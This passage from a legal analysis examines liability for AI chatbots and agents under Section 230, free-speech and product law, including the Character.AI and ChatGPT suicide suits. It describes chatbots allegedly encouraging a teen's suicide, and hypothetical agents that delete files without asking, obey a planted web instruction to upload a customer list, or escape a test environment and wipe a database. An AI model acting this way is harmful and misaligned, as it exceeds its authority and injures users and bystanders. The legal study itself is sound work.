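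The plaintiffs have the better argument for most of what a chatbot writes. A developer that meets the definition of a service can use the defence only if it also shows that another person or entity provided the information. The people who wrote the training data provided their own texts, not a new sentence about the plaintiff. A novelist who learned to write by reading thousands of books is still responsible for the novel. Amodei's point does not help much here, because a sentence that no employee chose was not necessarily created by an outsider. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at the oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, observing that AI-generated poems and polemics go beyond picking or digesting content, though a remark at oral argument has no legal force.

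The neutral-tool argument is much stronger when the model passes on what someone else wrote. Suppose a user asks whether a local builder is honest. If the chatbot quotes a customer's review that calls the builder a thief, the accusation came from the customer. If it confuses two builders with the same name, the accusation against this one came only from the system, much as in the case of the editor who cut the word "not". If the user asks for a fake review accusing the builder of theft, the accusation came from the user and the convincing details came from the model, and either side could cite Kozinski's opinion. A single answer could therefore contain both protected and unprotected sentences, as Roommate.com's website did.

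Jacobs doubts that any court would resolve these questions at the start of a case, since the parties would first need evidence about training data and system design.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first prominent ruling on a chatbot and product liability came from Florida, in a case about Character.AI, and did not depend on Section 230. People use the app to talk to chatbots called characters, many of which imitate fictional people or celebrities. Users can also create their own characters. The facts below are the plaintiff's allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage.

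Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, often romantically and sometimes sexually, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them. Within months he had withdrawn from his family and left his school basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told that character he would come home to her. The character urged him to, and he died by suicide soon afterwards.

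His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected what the characters wrote. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, 2025).

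Courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products. Plaintiffs who blamed violence on a video game or on *Dungeons & Dragons* books, for example, lost their product claims for that reason. Garcia complained about what the characters had written about sex and suicide. She also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She accepted that the conversations may have been what finally harmed Sewell, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged defects.

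That reasoning is more generous to plaintiffs than the Ninth Circuit's approach to YOLO, the anonymous messaging app, where a design claim failed because all the harm came through other users' messages. The difference makes sense if a chatbot's harm doesn't come through other users. But Conway's line between design and expression can be hard to apply. A missing age check is plainly separate from anything a character writes, but a character's habit of typing "Uhm", or of insisting that it is a real person, consists entirely of words, and she still counted human mannerisms as design. If a tendency in a model's output can be a design defect, the exception for ideas and expressions may be quite small.

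Conway also found that the defendants owed a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed the claims for failure to warn and deceptive trade practices to proceed. These concern what the companies built, released and told the public. The design ruling did not require her to treat a character's messages as Character Technologies' own, so *Garcia* is a decision about defect liability.

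### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The free-speech defence could defeat a claim even where Section 230 does not apply. In a motion quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, Character Technologies argued that courts had consistently thrown out suits against media and technology companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. It also argued that users had a right to receive the characters' output. Garcia replied that a system that predicts responses without understanding them expresses nothing, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

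Conway first held that the company could rely on its users' rights, comparing it to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a ban on selling beer to young men. The company also had to show that the output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that it was. Its lawyers had compared the characters to video game characters and to people on social media, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, where Barrett asked whether a platform that hands moderation over to an AI tool has still made a human, expressive choice about what to exclude.

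FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech advocacy group, calls the First Amendment analysis cursory. The criticism is partly fair, because if the right at stake is the reader's, it is not obvious why a human must have chosen the words. But Conway left the question open, and a fuller argument later in the case could have changed the answer.

Character Technologies' choice to rely on its users' rights also matters for Section 230. If a developer claims a chatbot's output as its own speech, a plaintiff can use the Third Circuit's reasoning about TikTok's recommendations to argue that the output can't also be information from someone else. A developer that relies on its users' right to read the output avoids this problem because it doesn't have to say whose speech the output is.

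Other courts will have to deal with the same defence. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on a federal lawsuit by a woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI.

### Google's part in Garcia

Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia answered that Google had supplied a component, as a company might supply tyres for a car. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the final product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

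Character Technologies had unusually close ties to Google. Its founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it to the public. They left in November 2021 to start the company. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's technology and rehire both men.

Conway held that using technology similar to LaMDA would not have been enough to make Google a component supplier. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and had provided computing services without which it would not have existed. Conway contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company's work with a carmaker to design car seats did not count as substantial participation. She let the component claim proceed, along with a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies'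 wrongdoing. The aiding claim requires actual knowledge, for which Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its own models. In a statement published by Futurism, Google denied creating, designing or managing the app "or any component part of it".

This part of *Garcia* comes closest to the usual supply chain for AI agents, in which one company trains the model and another builds the product. It suggests that a model developer faces more risk if it helps an application builder integrate its model than if it only sells access. Still, it is one trial judge's view of allegations that Garcia never had to prove. In July 2025 Conway refused permission for an early appeal, and the parties later settled before the court reached the merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports. No appeal court ruled on her holdings, and they do not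 bind other judges.

### The ChatGPT cases in California

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Adam first used ChatGPT for homework. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant, isolated him from his family when he talked about his mental health and at times offered methods of self-harm. Their amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, claims design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Among other design choices, they challenge the lack of safeguards for detecting suicidal thoughts.

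Similar suits followed. On 3 February 2026 the San Francisco court ordered the first twelve, including *Raine*, to be coordinated before a single judge, under a California procedure for related cases from different counties. The coordinated proceeding is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also known as JCCP 5431. The motion for coordination had covered eight of the twelve. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a summary on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that five of those eight concerned deaths, of people aged between 16 and 48.

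The coordination order decided where the cases would be heard, not whether ChatGPT's words are OpenAI's own or whether its design was defective. A federal ruling in April 2026 was also procedural. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that the judge refused to pause a suit over a murder-suicide while a similar state case went ahead.

The coordinated group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), an article on the local news site The San Francisco Focal. The article says the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service is still central. OpenAI's court filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service", which would keep it outside strict product liability.

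One of the newer suits bears directly on who creates a model's output. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, alleges that after his 15-year-old son Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas the boy had not asked for. If Habib can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to describe ChatGPT as a neutral tool that only answered the boy's prompts. Habib also alleges that ChatGPT complied when Mathias wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, which is closer to an agent's work than to conversation.

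### Images that users ask for

The neutral-tool argument is most persuasive when a user asks for exactly the harmful thing the system makes. Ashley St. Clair, a writer, sued Elon Musk's company xAI after users of the social network X had xAI's chatbot, Grok, turn photographs of her into sexual images. In February 2026 the case, *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp*, was before the federal court in Manhattan. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg named it as a case to watch in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

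xAI could say that the users chose the victim, supplied the photograph and asked for the result, much as they might have used photo-editing software. St. Clair could answer that an ordinary photograph is lawful, and that Grok did the work that made it abusive. Kozinski's example of the deleted "not" supports her, because there too an innocent original became harmful through the company's own alteration. The example does not fit perfectly, because nobody had asked the editor to remove the word, whereas Grok's users requested the change. Still, St. Clair does not need to show that xAI was solely responsible. The statute removes protection from a company that is responsible "in part", and a system that generates the harmful portion of an image has done more than carry it. That is an inference from *Roommates.com*, not a holding about image generators.

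### When the agent deletes files

Suppose a design studio asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a folder of finished work. The studio sues the application builder, arguing that the agent should have asked before permanently erasing anything.

Section 230 should not protect the builder. The studio is not treating anyone as the publisher or speaker of information, and the loss would be the same whatever the files contained. A claim over a missing confirmation step also meets the duty test from *Lemmon*, as it did for the email agent. This is an inference from those rulings, but a fairly safe one.

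An exception applies when the deletion is itself a form of moderation. If a forum uses an agent to remove users' posts and a user sues, the forum can cite Kozinski's statement that the immunity covers deciding whether to exclude material that others want to post online. Another part of Section 230 protects good-faith efforts to restrict access to material that a provider or user finds objectionable, which might cover an agent that deletes messages as abusive spam. Rulings on human and automated moderators support the forum, though applying them to an agent would be a small extension.

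The builder might instead raise a free-speech defence, since an agent deletes files by writing a command, and a command is text. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer code can be speech but allowed the government to restrict what the code does when someone runs it. Deleting the studio's work conveys no message, and Conway was unwilling to assume that even a chatbot's conversation is speech. The defence therefore looks very weak, although this too is an inference.

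### When the agent posts its user's message

A tenant dictates a review calling a landlord a thief and tells an agent to publish it. The agent posts it word for word, and the landlord sues the agent's builder. Section 230 probably applies here, because the tenant is the information content provider and the landlord wants to hold the builder responsible for publishing the tenant's words. Kozinski's opinion supports protection even if the agent corrects the spelling or shortens the review. Of the four situations, existing rulings apply most directly to this one.

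The protection weakens as the agent contributes more. If the tenant types only "write something about my awful landlord" and the agent invents the theft, the accusation comes from the model. The builder then faces the same problem as a chatbot developer, and the answer is again an inference.

The tenant may also never have meant to publish anything. Kozinski discussed an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which a newsletter editor published an email accusing someone of owning stolen art. An editor loses immunity if he does not believe the material was offered for publication, because the decision to publish it is then his own. By analogy, a builder whose agent posts a tenant's private note could not claim immunity on the ground that the tenant wrote it. The same reasoning would hurt the builder of the accounting firm's email agent, because although the client's file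 came from someone else, nobody had offered it for sending to a stranger.

*Batzel* does not apply neatly when software does the posting, because its editor had beliefs about the sender's purpose, and a court would have to decide whose beliefs count. The log of what the tenant asked for seems the best substitute for the editor's beliefs.

Free speech protects the tenant's honest opinions, and under Conway's ruling the builder could try to rely on its users' free speech rights. Those rights would not protect a knowingly false accusation of theft, which can be defamatory whoever posts it.

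### When the agent obeys a planted instruction

An agent researching suppliers for a firm opens a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to upload the firm's customer list to an outside address, and the agent complies. Because the attacker provided the instruction, the developer could make a serious argument for immunity.

The builder could cite *Green v. America Online* (2003). A man sued AOL because another user had sent him a program that froze his computer, and the Third Circuit held that Section 230 protected AOL. The court rejected the argument that a harmful program is not "information". By that reasoning, a hidden command is also information from someone else. The builder could add that any duty to recognise malicious instructions is a duty to screen what outsiders write, and that the firm would have suffered no harm if the page had contained no such instructions.

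But AOL only carried the program, while in the supplier case the builder's own system acted on what it received. The firm complains that the agent could send out a customer list without asking, not that the builder published the attacker's text, which no person may ever have read. A confirmation step, or a rule against uploading files while browsing unfamiliar sites, would have prevented the loss without any review of web pages. The model also issued the command to upload the list, so the builder arguably contributed to the unlawful part of the event.

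The claim passes the duty test, but it fails the content-independence test if a court asks only whether the harm would have happened without the attacker's text. The duty test should prevail, because courts developed the other test for harms caused by people reading or watching something, and it fits poorly when text instructs a machine. A claim that the builder should have filtered out malicious pages is more vulnerable, like the claim over screening the accounting firm's incoming mail.

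The law is clearer for a website that merely hosts the attacker's text, for example in a comment under a product review. A suit against that website would fault it for failing to remove a post, and established rulings protect it from such claims. The conclusions about the agent's builder are inferences. A free speech defense is unlikely to help the builder either, because no reader's right to receive the instruction is at stake.

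### When the agent calls someone else's plug-in

A plug-in is an outside company's program that an agent can use to fetch information or carry out a task. Suppose an AI travel agent calls an airline's plug-in, which returns the wrong baggage allowance, and the agent repeats it to the user. The airline provided the information, so the agent's developer has a good Section 230 defence under rulings on services that pass on other people's material. If the plug-in returned the right figure and the agent misreported it, the error came from the model. By inference from *Roommates.com*, the defence would then probably fail.

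A plug-in can also act, for instance by cancelling a booking. If the agent asks it to cancel the wrong booking, the case is like the deleted folder, and neither Section 230 nor free speech seems to apply. If the agent's request is correct but the plug-in cancels the wrong booking, the builder has a good factual argument that the fault lay elsewhere. That argument concerns responsibility for the harm, not publishing, so Section 230 has no bearing on it.

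The builder could still face a claim that it chose an unreliable plug-in. It might answer that selecting a plug-in resembles recommending a post, which most appeal courts treat as publishing. The analogy is weak because the agent uses the plug-in to perform a task rather than presenting it to an audience. A menu from which the user picks a plug-in would be closer to the recommendation cases, because the builder would be displaying other companies' products for the user to choose from.

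## Is an AI agent a product, and which victims can use product law?

The design studio whose agent deleted a folder of finished work would probably get past Section 230 and the free-speech defence. Its claim could still fail before a jury looked at the agent's design, because product law covers only products, imposes strict liability only on businesses that sell or distribute them, and compensates only some kinds of loss. The limit on losses will probably defeat more claims over agents than the argument that software is not a product.

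### Products, services and software

Section 19 of the third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", such as a car or a tin of soup. Other items count if the context of their distribution and use is "sufficiently analogous" to that of tangible property, and plaintiffs who sue over software rely on those words. A service is not a product, so a customer whose scalp is burnt by a hairdresser must normally prove that the hairdresser was careless.

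For decades American courts treated software as a service and left most disputes to the contract users accept before installing it, as McWaters and Stubblefield explain in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (2026). In 2020 the Third Circuit applied section 19 in a New Jersey case and held that a risk-assessment algorithm was not a product, according to the American Law Institute's *Third Circuit Turns to Restatement 3rd of Torts in Products Liability Claim* (2020). In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial judge held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, reasoning that the claim concerned the app's design and not any ideas in it. Judge Conway took the same view of Character.AI in *Garcia*. *Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2026) attributes such inconsistency to a lack of authority to guide trial courts.

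Whether an AI agent counts as a product matters less than the debate suggests. K.G.M. won her verdict in negligence, although Judge Kuhl had ruled in October 2023 that social media platforms are not products. Under the Third Restatement, a design claim depends on reasonableness anyway, as a negligence claim does. Product status matters more in California, where a strict liability plaintiff can also win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. It also matters when the defendant is a reseller that did nothing careless.

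### A mushroom guide and a compass

The main precedent against treating information as a product is the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms, ate them, and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had bought copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the book.

The judges distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. They worried that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. The plaintiffs suggested limiting the rule to books of instructions for dangerous activities, but the judges thought such a line would be too hard to draw. They also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts.

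The plaintiffs' best argument was that several courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, including one chart that left out the highest land near a landing site. The Ninth Circuit accepted those rulings but distinguished charts from books, reasoning that a chart, like a compass, is a technical tool. It added that software might be another such tool when it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce. Later plaintiffs can use this remark, although it was not necessary to the decision.

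A chatbot that tells a forager a mushroom is safe to eat falls between the book and the compass. Its answer reads like a page of the encyclopedia, but the developer's own system composed it, whereas Putnam did not write the encyclopedia. An agent that deletes a folder is much closer to the compass, because nobody reads the deletion or learns an idea from it. The agent's lack of moving parts does not matter, because the judges noted that a compass can injure someone by leading them over a cliff as well as by exploding in their hand.

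### Why courts look at single functions

An app combines technology, content and services, so classifying the whole app as a product or not a product will be wrong about some of it. Judge Gonzalez Rogers considered the product question one feature at a time, as she had with the social media companies' Section 230 defence. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), she asked whether each function was more like personal property or ideas, content and free expression. She found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged product components in their claims about weak age checks, poor parental controls and obstacles to deleting accounts.

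A court that calls a platform a service may still leave open whether parts of it are products. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California trial court thought Facebook as a whole was closer to a service than a product, but did not decide whether its recommendation algorithms might be products.

This approach favours claims about an agent's controls. A missing confirmation step, a default that lets the agent erase files permanently, and the lack of an undo button all resemble a missing guard on a power saw. Each is a fixed part of the design that every customer receives.

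Claims about the model's judgement are harder. In *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025), in a ruling quoted by the law firm Benesch, a federal judge in California dismissed product claims about TikTok's system for reporting videos because the plaintiffs objected to the company's decisions about particular videos, not to how the reporting tool worked. An agent's builder could likewise argue that the studio objects only to one bad decision about one folder. But TikTok made its decisions after users filed reports, as part of running its service, whereas an agent's customers pay for it to make decisions. If a studio can show that the agent often picks the wrong folder, its objection is to how the tool works.

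AI companies are making the same objection in court. In a suit by a father whose son had died by suicide, Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). OpenAI has told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Google's argument has some force when applied to a sentence the model wrote once for one user, but little when applied to an agent's power to erase files without asking, because that power is the same in every session.

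### What counts as selling or distributing an agent

Section 1 of the third Restatement, reproduced on the legal teaching site Open Casebook, applies to anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products". Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased agent on its own servers, and the agent gets out of the test environment and wipes a stranger's database. The developer has not sold or distributed the agent, so on the natural reading of section 1 the stranger has no strict product liability claim.

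The stranger could still sue in negligence, which has no sale requirement, over how the company ran the test. That may be the better claim because the developer was also the deployer, so the stranger can challenge what the company did with the agent without proving that the design was defective. If the developer had instead given the agent to outside customers as a free trial, the phrase "otherwise distributing" would probably cover it.

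It is less clear whether a hosted agent is a product. The customer types a request into a browser, the model runs in the developer's data centre, and the developer can replace it overnight. The developer can argue that it provides a service because it never hands anything over.

Strict product liability can apply even when the customer doesn't own the product. In *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970), the California Supreme Court extended it to companies that lease goods. But a customer who leases a truck takes possession of it, unlike the user of a hosted agent. Plaintiffs therefore have a better argument under section 19's test of analogy. A builder that offers the same ready-made agent to thousands of customers, none of whom can inspect its workings, distributes it much as a manufacturer distributes goods. A consultancy that programs a custom agent for one firm has a stronger argument that it is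 providing a service.

Part of the problem does not arise for some agents because they run partly on the customer's computer. With many coding agents, a remote model chooses each command and a small installed program carries it out. If that program lacks a confirmation step, the customer can argue that the defect is in software the builder distributed.

If an AI agent is a product, California's rule for retailers could, by analogy, make an application builder strictly liable for defects in a model it licensed from another developer. A car dealer in California is strictly liable for a defect the manufacturer caused, because the dealer is part of the business that brings the car to market and can settle the cost with the manufacturer later.

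The model developer's liability depends on a component rule like the one Judge Conway applied to Google, which appears in section 5 of the third Restatement. The Florida Bar explains that this section reflects the view that makers of finished products know those products best and may be the right ones to hold accountable. A developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model would rely on that reasoning.

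### People who never bought the agent

The leading case on bystanders is the California Supreme Court's *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969). Sandra Elmore was driving a Rambler station wagon bought new the month before. A driver behind her saw sparks under the car before it swerved across the road and struck Anna Waters's vehicle. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had come loose and that nothing Elmore did could have caused this.

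Both women sued the manufacturer and the dealer, but the trial judge ended the case before the jury could decide it. Waters faced another obstacle because she had neither bought nor used the Rambler. The second Restatement had taken no position on bystanders, and when it appeared in 1965, no court had allowed them to sue in strict liability.

The California Supreme Court revived both claims. It reasoned that bystanders, if anything, need more protection than buyers, because a buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker. It also held that strict liability does not require a contract between the victim and the manufacturer.

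Many of the people an agent can harm are in Waters's position. The client whose file went to a stranger never chose the accounting firm's email agent, and the owner of a website that an agent overloads may not know the agent exists. Neither accepted the builder's terms of use, so a cap on damages in those terms should not bind them.

But *Elmore* is about personal injury. Waters could sue because a car hit hers and injured her. The client and the website owner have suffered no bodily harm, and strict liability does not cover their losses just because they are bystanders.

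### The economic loss rule

Courts generally do not let a buyer recover in tort for purely financial loss from a product that did not work. The standard explanation comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986). Turbines on supertankers had broken down because of defects in design and manufacture. The companies that had chartered the ships sought more than $8 million for repairs and lost income, although the failures had injured nobody and damaged only the turbines. The Court unanimously held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no tort duty to prevent a product from damaging itself.

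The justices reasoned that safety, the main concern of product liability, is less pressing when only the product is damaged. They added that businesses can insure against a breakdown and can bargain for a warranty, which can cover lost profits, or accept less protection for a lower price. The Court also feared that claims would have no natural end, since the charterers' customers, and then those customers' customers, could all sue over the same delay.

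*East River* was a shipping case under federal law, so it does not bind state courts, but most states follow a similar rule. It has several exceptions and gaps:

- The rule does not apply to bodily injury or to damage to "other property", meaning property other than the product itself.
- Some states have allowed claims when a product put people or other property in danger, even if it damaged only itself. The Court mentioned Alaska's version and rejected it as too unpredictable.
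- California allows some negligence claims for lost income where the parties have a special relationship. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a contractor that was slow to finish work on its premises, although the contractor had been working for the landlord.
- The holding in *East River* concerned commercial buyers. Consumers' rights depend on state law.

### Which agent losses qualify?

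The strict-liability column below assumes that the agent is a product and that the defendant distributed it. The entries for data and records are inferences from the general rules.

| Harm | Strict product liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | Yes, for users and bystanders | Yes |
| Lost data | Unsettled: are the files "other property"? | Unsettled for the same reason |
| Interrupted business | Only if it follows damage to other property | The same, with narrow exceptions |
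| Wrong purchases | No | Rarely |
| Leaked records | No | Sometimes, for distress or harm to a person's reputation |

Lost data is the most contestable row. The studio's best authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Saratoga Fishing Co. v. J. M. Martinac & Co.* (1997), about a fishing boat that caught fire and sank. The Court treated equipment that the boat's first owner had added, such as a net and a spare skiff, as other property, not part of the boat. The studio likewise brought its own designs to the agent. If an agent erased only files it had just created, the loss would look more like the result of a product failing to perform.

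The builder would answer that a file is not tangible and that the studio's disk works as well as before. *Winter* helps the builder, since the judges described product law as "geared to the tangible world". The builder could add that the studio is a business that could have kept backups and bought insurance.

The studio has the better argument about the rule's purpose. The economic loss rule limits buyers to contract claims when a product is worth less than they paid, but the studio lost something it already owned. If the agent had run a machine that shredded paper drawings, the drawings would clearly count as other property. Judges who stick to the Restatement's wording may still side with the builder.

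Tort law usually doesn't cover lost income on its own. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *The Economic Loss Doctrine* gives the example of a new dump truck whose brakes fail while it is parked. The truck rolls into a guard-rail and spends three weeks in the repair shop, and the owner generally cannot recover the profits lost in those weeks. But courts do allow claims for lost income that results from damage to property other than the defective product. If the deleted designs count as property, the studio may also be able to claim for the work it turned away while recreating them. If an agent takes an online shop offline for a day but damages nothing, the shop generally cannot recover its lost profits.

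Wrong purchases are easier to classify. If a firm's agent orders 400 chairs instead of 40, the firm has lost only money and must rely on the shop's returns policy or its contract with the agent's builder. That contract may exclude lost profits or cap the builder's liability, which *East River* accepts as a normal bargain between businesses. But if an agent orders the wrong medicine for a patient, who takes it and falls ill, the patient has suffered bodily injury and can sue, even though the flaw in the agent may be the same.

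A victim whose records are leaked is in the weakest position. The accounting firm has a contract with the builder, but its client does not. In California, the ruling in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* still leaves the client room to argue negligence over distress or a damaged reputation. A client that is itself a company and lost only a business deal would probably have no product claim against the builder.

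## When does an unwanted action show that the design was defective?

Even if the design studio convinces a judge that its agent is a product and that the deleted files are property, it still has to show that the agent's design was defective. The deletion alone is weak evidence of a defect, because a badly worded request could also have caused it, as could an error that no affordable design would have caught.

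### Consumer expectations and risk-utility

American courts judge designs mainly by two tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which California courts call risk-benefit, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits and considers what a safer version would have cost.

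California uses both tests, following the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a sloping building site. When his load of lumber seemed to tip, co-workers shouted at him to jump, and a falling piece hit him as he scrambled away. His experts testified that the loader needed a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers (extending arms that steady a machine). The manufacturer's experts blamed his inexperience and the steep ground, and argued that seat belts would have made it harder to escape. The jury found for the manufacturer, ten to two.

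The court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had told jurors to decide whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". That wording could lead a jury to excuse any danger that consumers already knew about. Since *Barker*, a plaintiff can win under either test. Under the risk-benefit test, jurors may consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been.

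The ruling also shifted part of the burden of proof. Under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The court placed this burden on the manufacturer because it has most of the technical evidence about alternative designs and their cost. Jurors may also use hindsight, so a manufacturer that took reasonable precautions can still lose a strict liability claim.

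Section 2(b) of the third Restatement requires the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Model jury instructions from New Jersey Courts describe such an alternative as practical, feasible and safer overall. In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, Henderson and Twerski defend the rule, which they helped to draft, and argue that most American courts already required an alternative design in most cases.

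Some states reject this requirement. Nevada's highest court, in an opinion that CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)* reproduces, thought it unfair to require this proof from every plaintiff instead of letting plaintiffs choose whether to offer it. The Connecticut Supreme Court (2016) notes that it rejected a draft of the same requirement in an earlier case.

The difference matters a great deal for AI agents because the builder has the error rates, the test results and the records of safeguards its engineers considered and dropped. In a Restatement state, the studio would need to obtain that material and pay an expert to prove an alternative design from it. In California, the builder would have to produce and explain it.

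### When surprise is enough

The consumer-expectation test looks easier for plaintiffs because they do not have to discuss alternative designs. The Supreme Court of California restricted it in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). Another car had skidded into Terri Soule's Camaro, and a front wheel broke loose and collapsed towards her. She argued that the wheel had crushed the floor against her feet and broken her ankles. General Motors blamed the force of the crash. The jury awarded her $1.65 million.

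The court upheld the award but held that the jury should not have been allowed to apply the consumer-expectation test, because ordinary drivers do not know how a car's frame should behave in a particular collision. The test applies when everyday experience shows that a product did not meet minimum safety standards, such as when a car explodes at a stoplight. In those cases the manufacturer may not defend itself with expert evidence about the design's risks and benefits, which is why plaintiffs like the test.

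Harcourt relied on it alone in the California Court of Appeal's *Mallory Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Four days after she bought a Tesla Model X, she left the key fob inside with a door open. Her two-year-old son climbed in and set the car moving, and it pinned her against a wall. The car had no start button, so a driver only had to press the brake and shift into gear. It had an optional PIN lock, but Harcourt had not known about it.

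The plaintiff lost. The appeal judges accepted that parents may not expect a toddler to be able to drive off, but almost every injury is unexpected, and if surprise were enough, nearly every product that hurt someone would be defective. The trial judge had remarked that she might be right about the car, but she had given up the risk-benefit test, so there was nothing left for the jury to decide.

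An agent that wiped a computer's disk when asked to read out today's appointments would resemble the car that explodes at a stoplight. The studio's case is harder because the studio asked for more disk space, which required some deletion, and most people have no settled idea of how reliably software can tell finished work from clutter. After *Harcourt*, the studio would be unwise to rely on consumer expectations alone.

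Expectations can also change. People who have read many warnings that agents make mistakes may come to expect less of them, which would make a defect harder to prove under this test. A builder that advertises protection against destructive commands raises expectations.

### Errors that no line of code explains

When a conventional program deletes the wrong file, an expert can usually find the instruction that did it and show the conditions under which it runs. When an AI agent deletes finished designs, no engineer wrote an instruction to do so, and the agent's choice depends on billions of numerical values in its model. Many systems also choose with some randomness among the likely next steps, so the same request may lead to a deletion once and cause no harm the next thousand times.

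The builder can argue from this that the error was too rare to show a bad design, that nobody could have predicted it, and that the studio cannot show the design caused it.

A design can be defective even if it rarely causes an unwanted action, because courts judge it across all its uses. The likelihood of harm is only one of the *Barker* factors, which also include the gravity of the harm and the cost of preventing it. Unpredictability is also a limited defence, because anyone who builds an agent that can delete files can foresee that it will sometimes delete the wrong ones, even if nobody could have foreseen this particular deletion.

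The argument about cause is stronger, and courts have dealt with a version of it in litigation over cars. Drivers sued Toyota over sudden acceleration that some experts attributed to software. According to Midpage's case summary, *In re Toyota Motor Corp*, the federal judge excluded testimony about a "full-throttle bug" because the theory could have been tested but wasn't, yet still found enough evidence of a design defect for a jury to consider. Claims Journal's *Toyota Must Face Trial in Federal Sudden-Acceleration Case* (2013) reports that the judge rejected the manufacturing-defect and negligence claims of the plaintiff, Ida St. John, who was hurt in her Camry.

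The ruling came from a trial court before any verdict, so it carries modest weight. It suggests that a plaintiff can get a design-defect claim to a jury without identifying the faulty code. However, an expert who names a particular fault will probably have to test for it.

### The model, the software around it, or the malfunction itself

The studio could blame the developer's training, arguing that it rewarded the model for finishing tasks and did too little to make it stop and ask. The alternative design would then be a model trained differently, and the evidence would have to be statistical.

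In a hypothetical test, experts rerun the studio's task 10,000 times. The product's model deletes finished work 40 times, while a version the developer could have released instead does so 4 times. The alternative would have avoided 36 of the 40 deletions, so there is roughly a 90 per cent chance that it would have avoided the studio's. That meets the usual civil standard, which requires a plaintiff to show that something is more likely than not. If the alternative had deleted work 25 times, it would have avoided only 15 of the 40 deletions, and the chance would fall to about 38 per cent. The studio would then probably lose on causation, even though the alternative was clearly safer.

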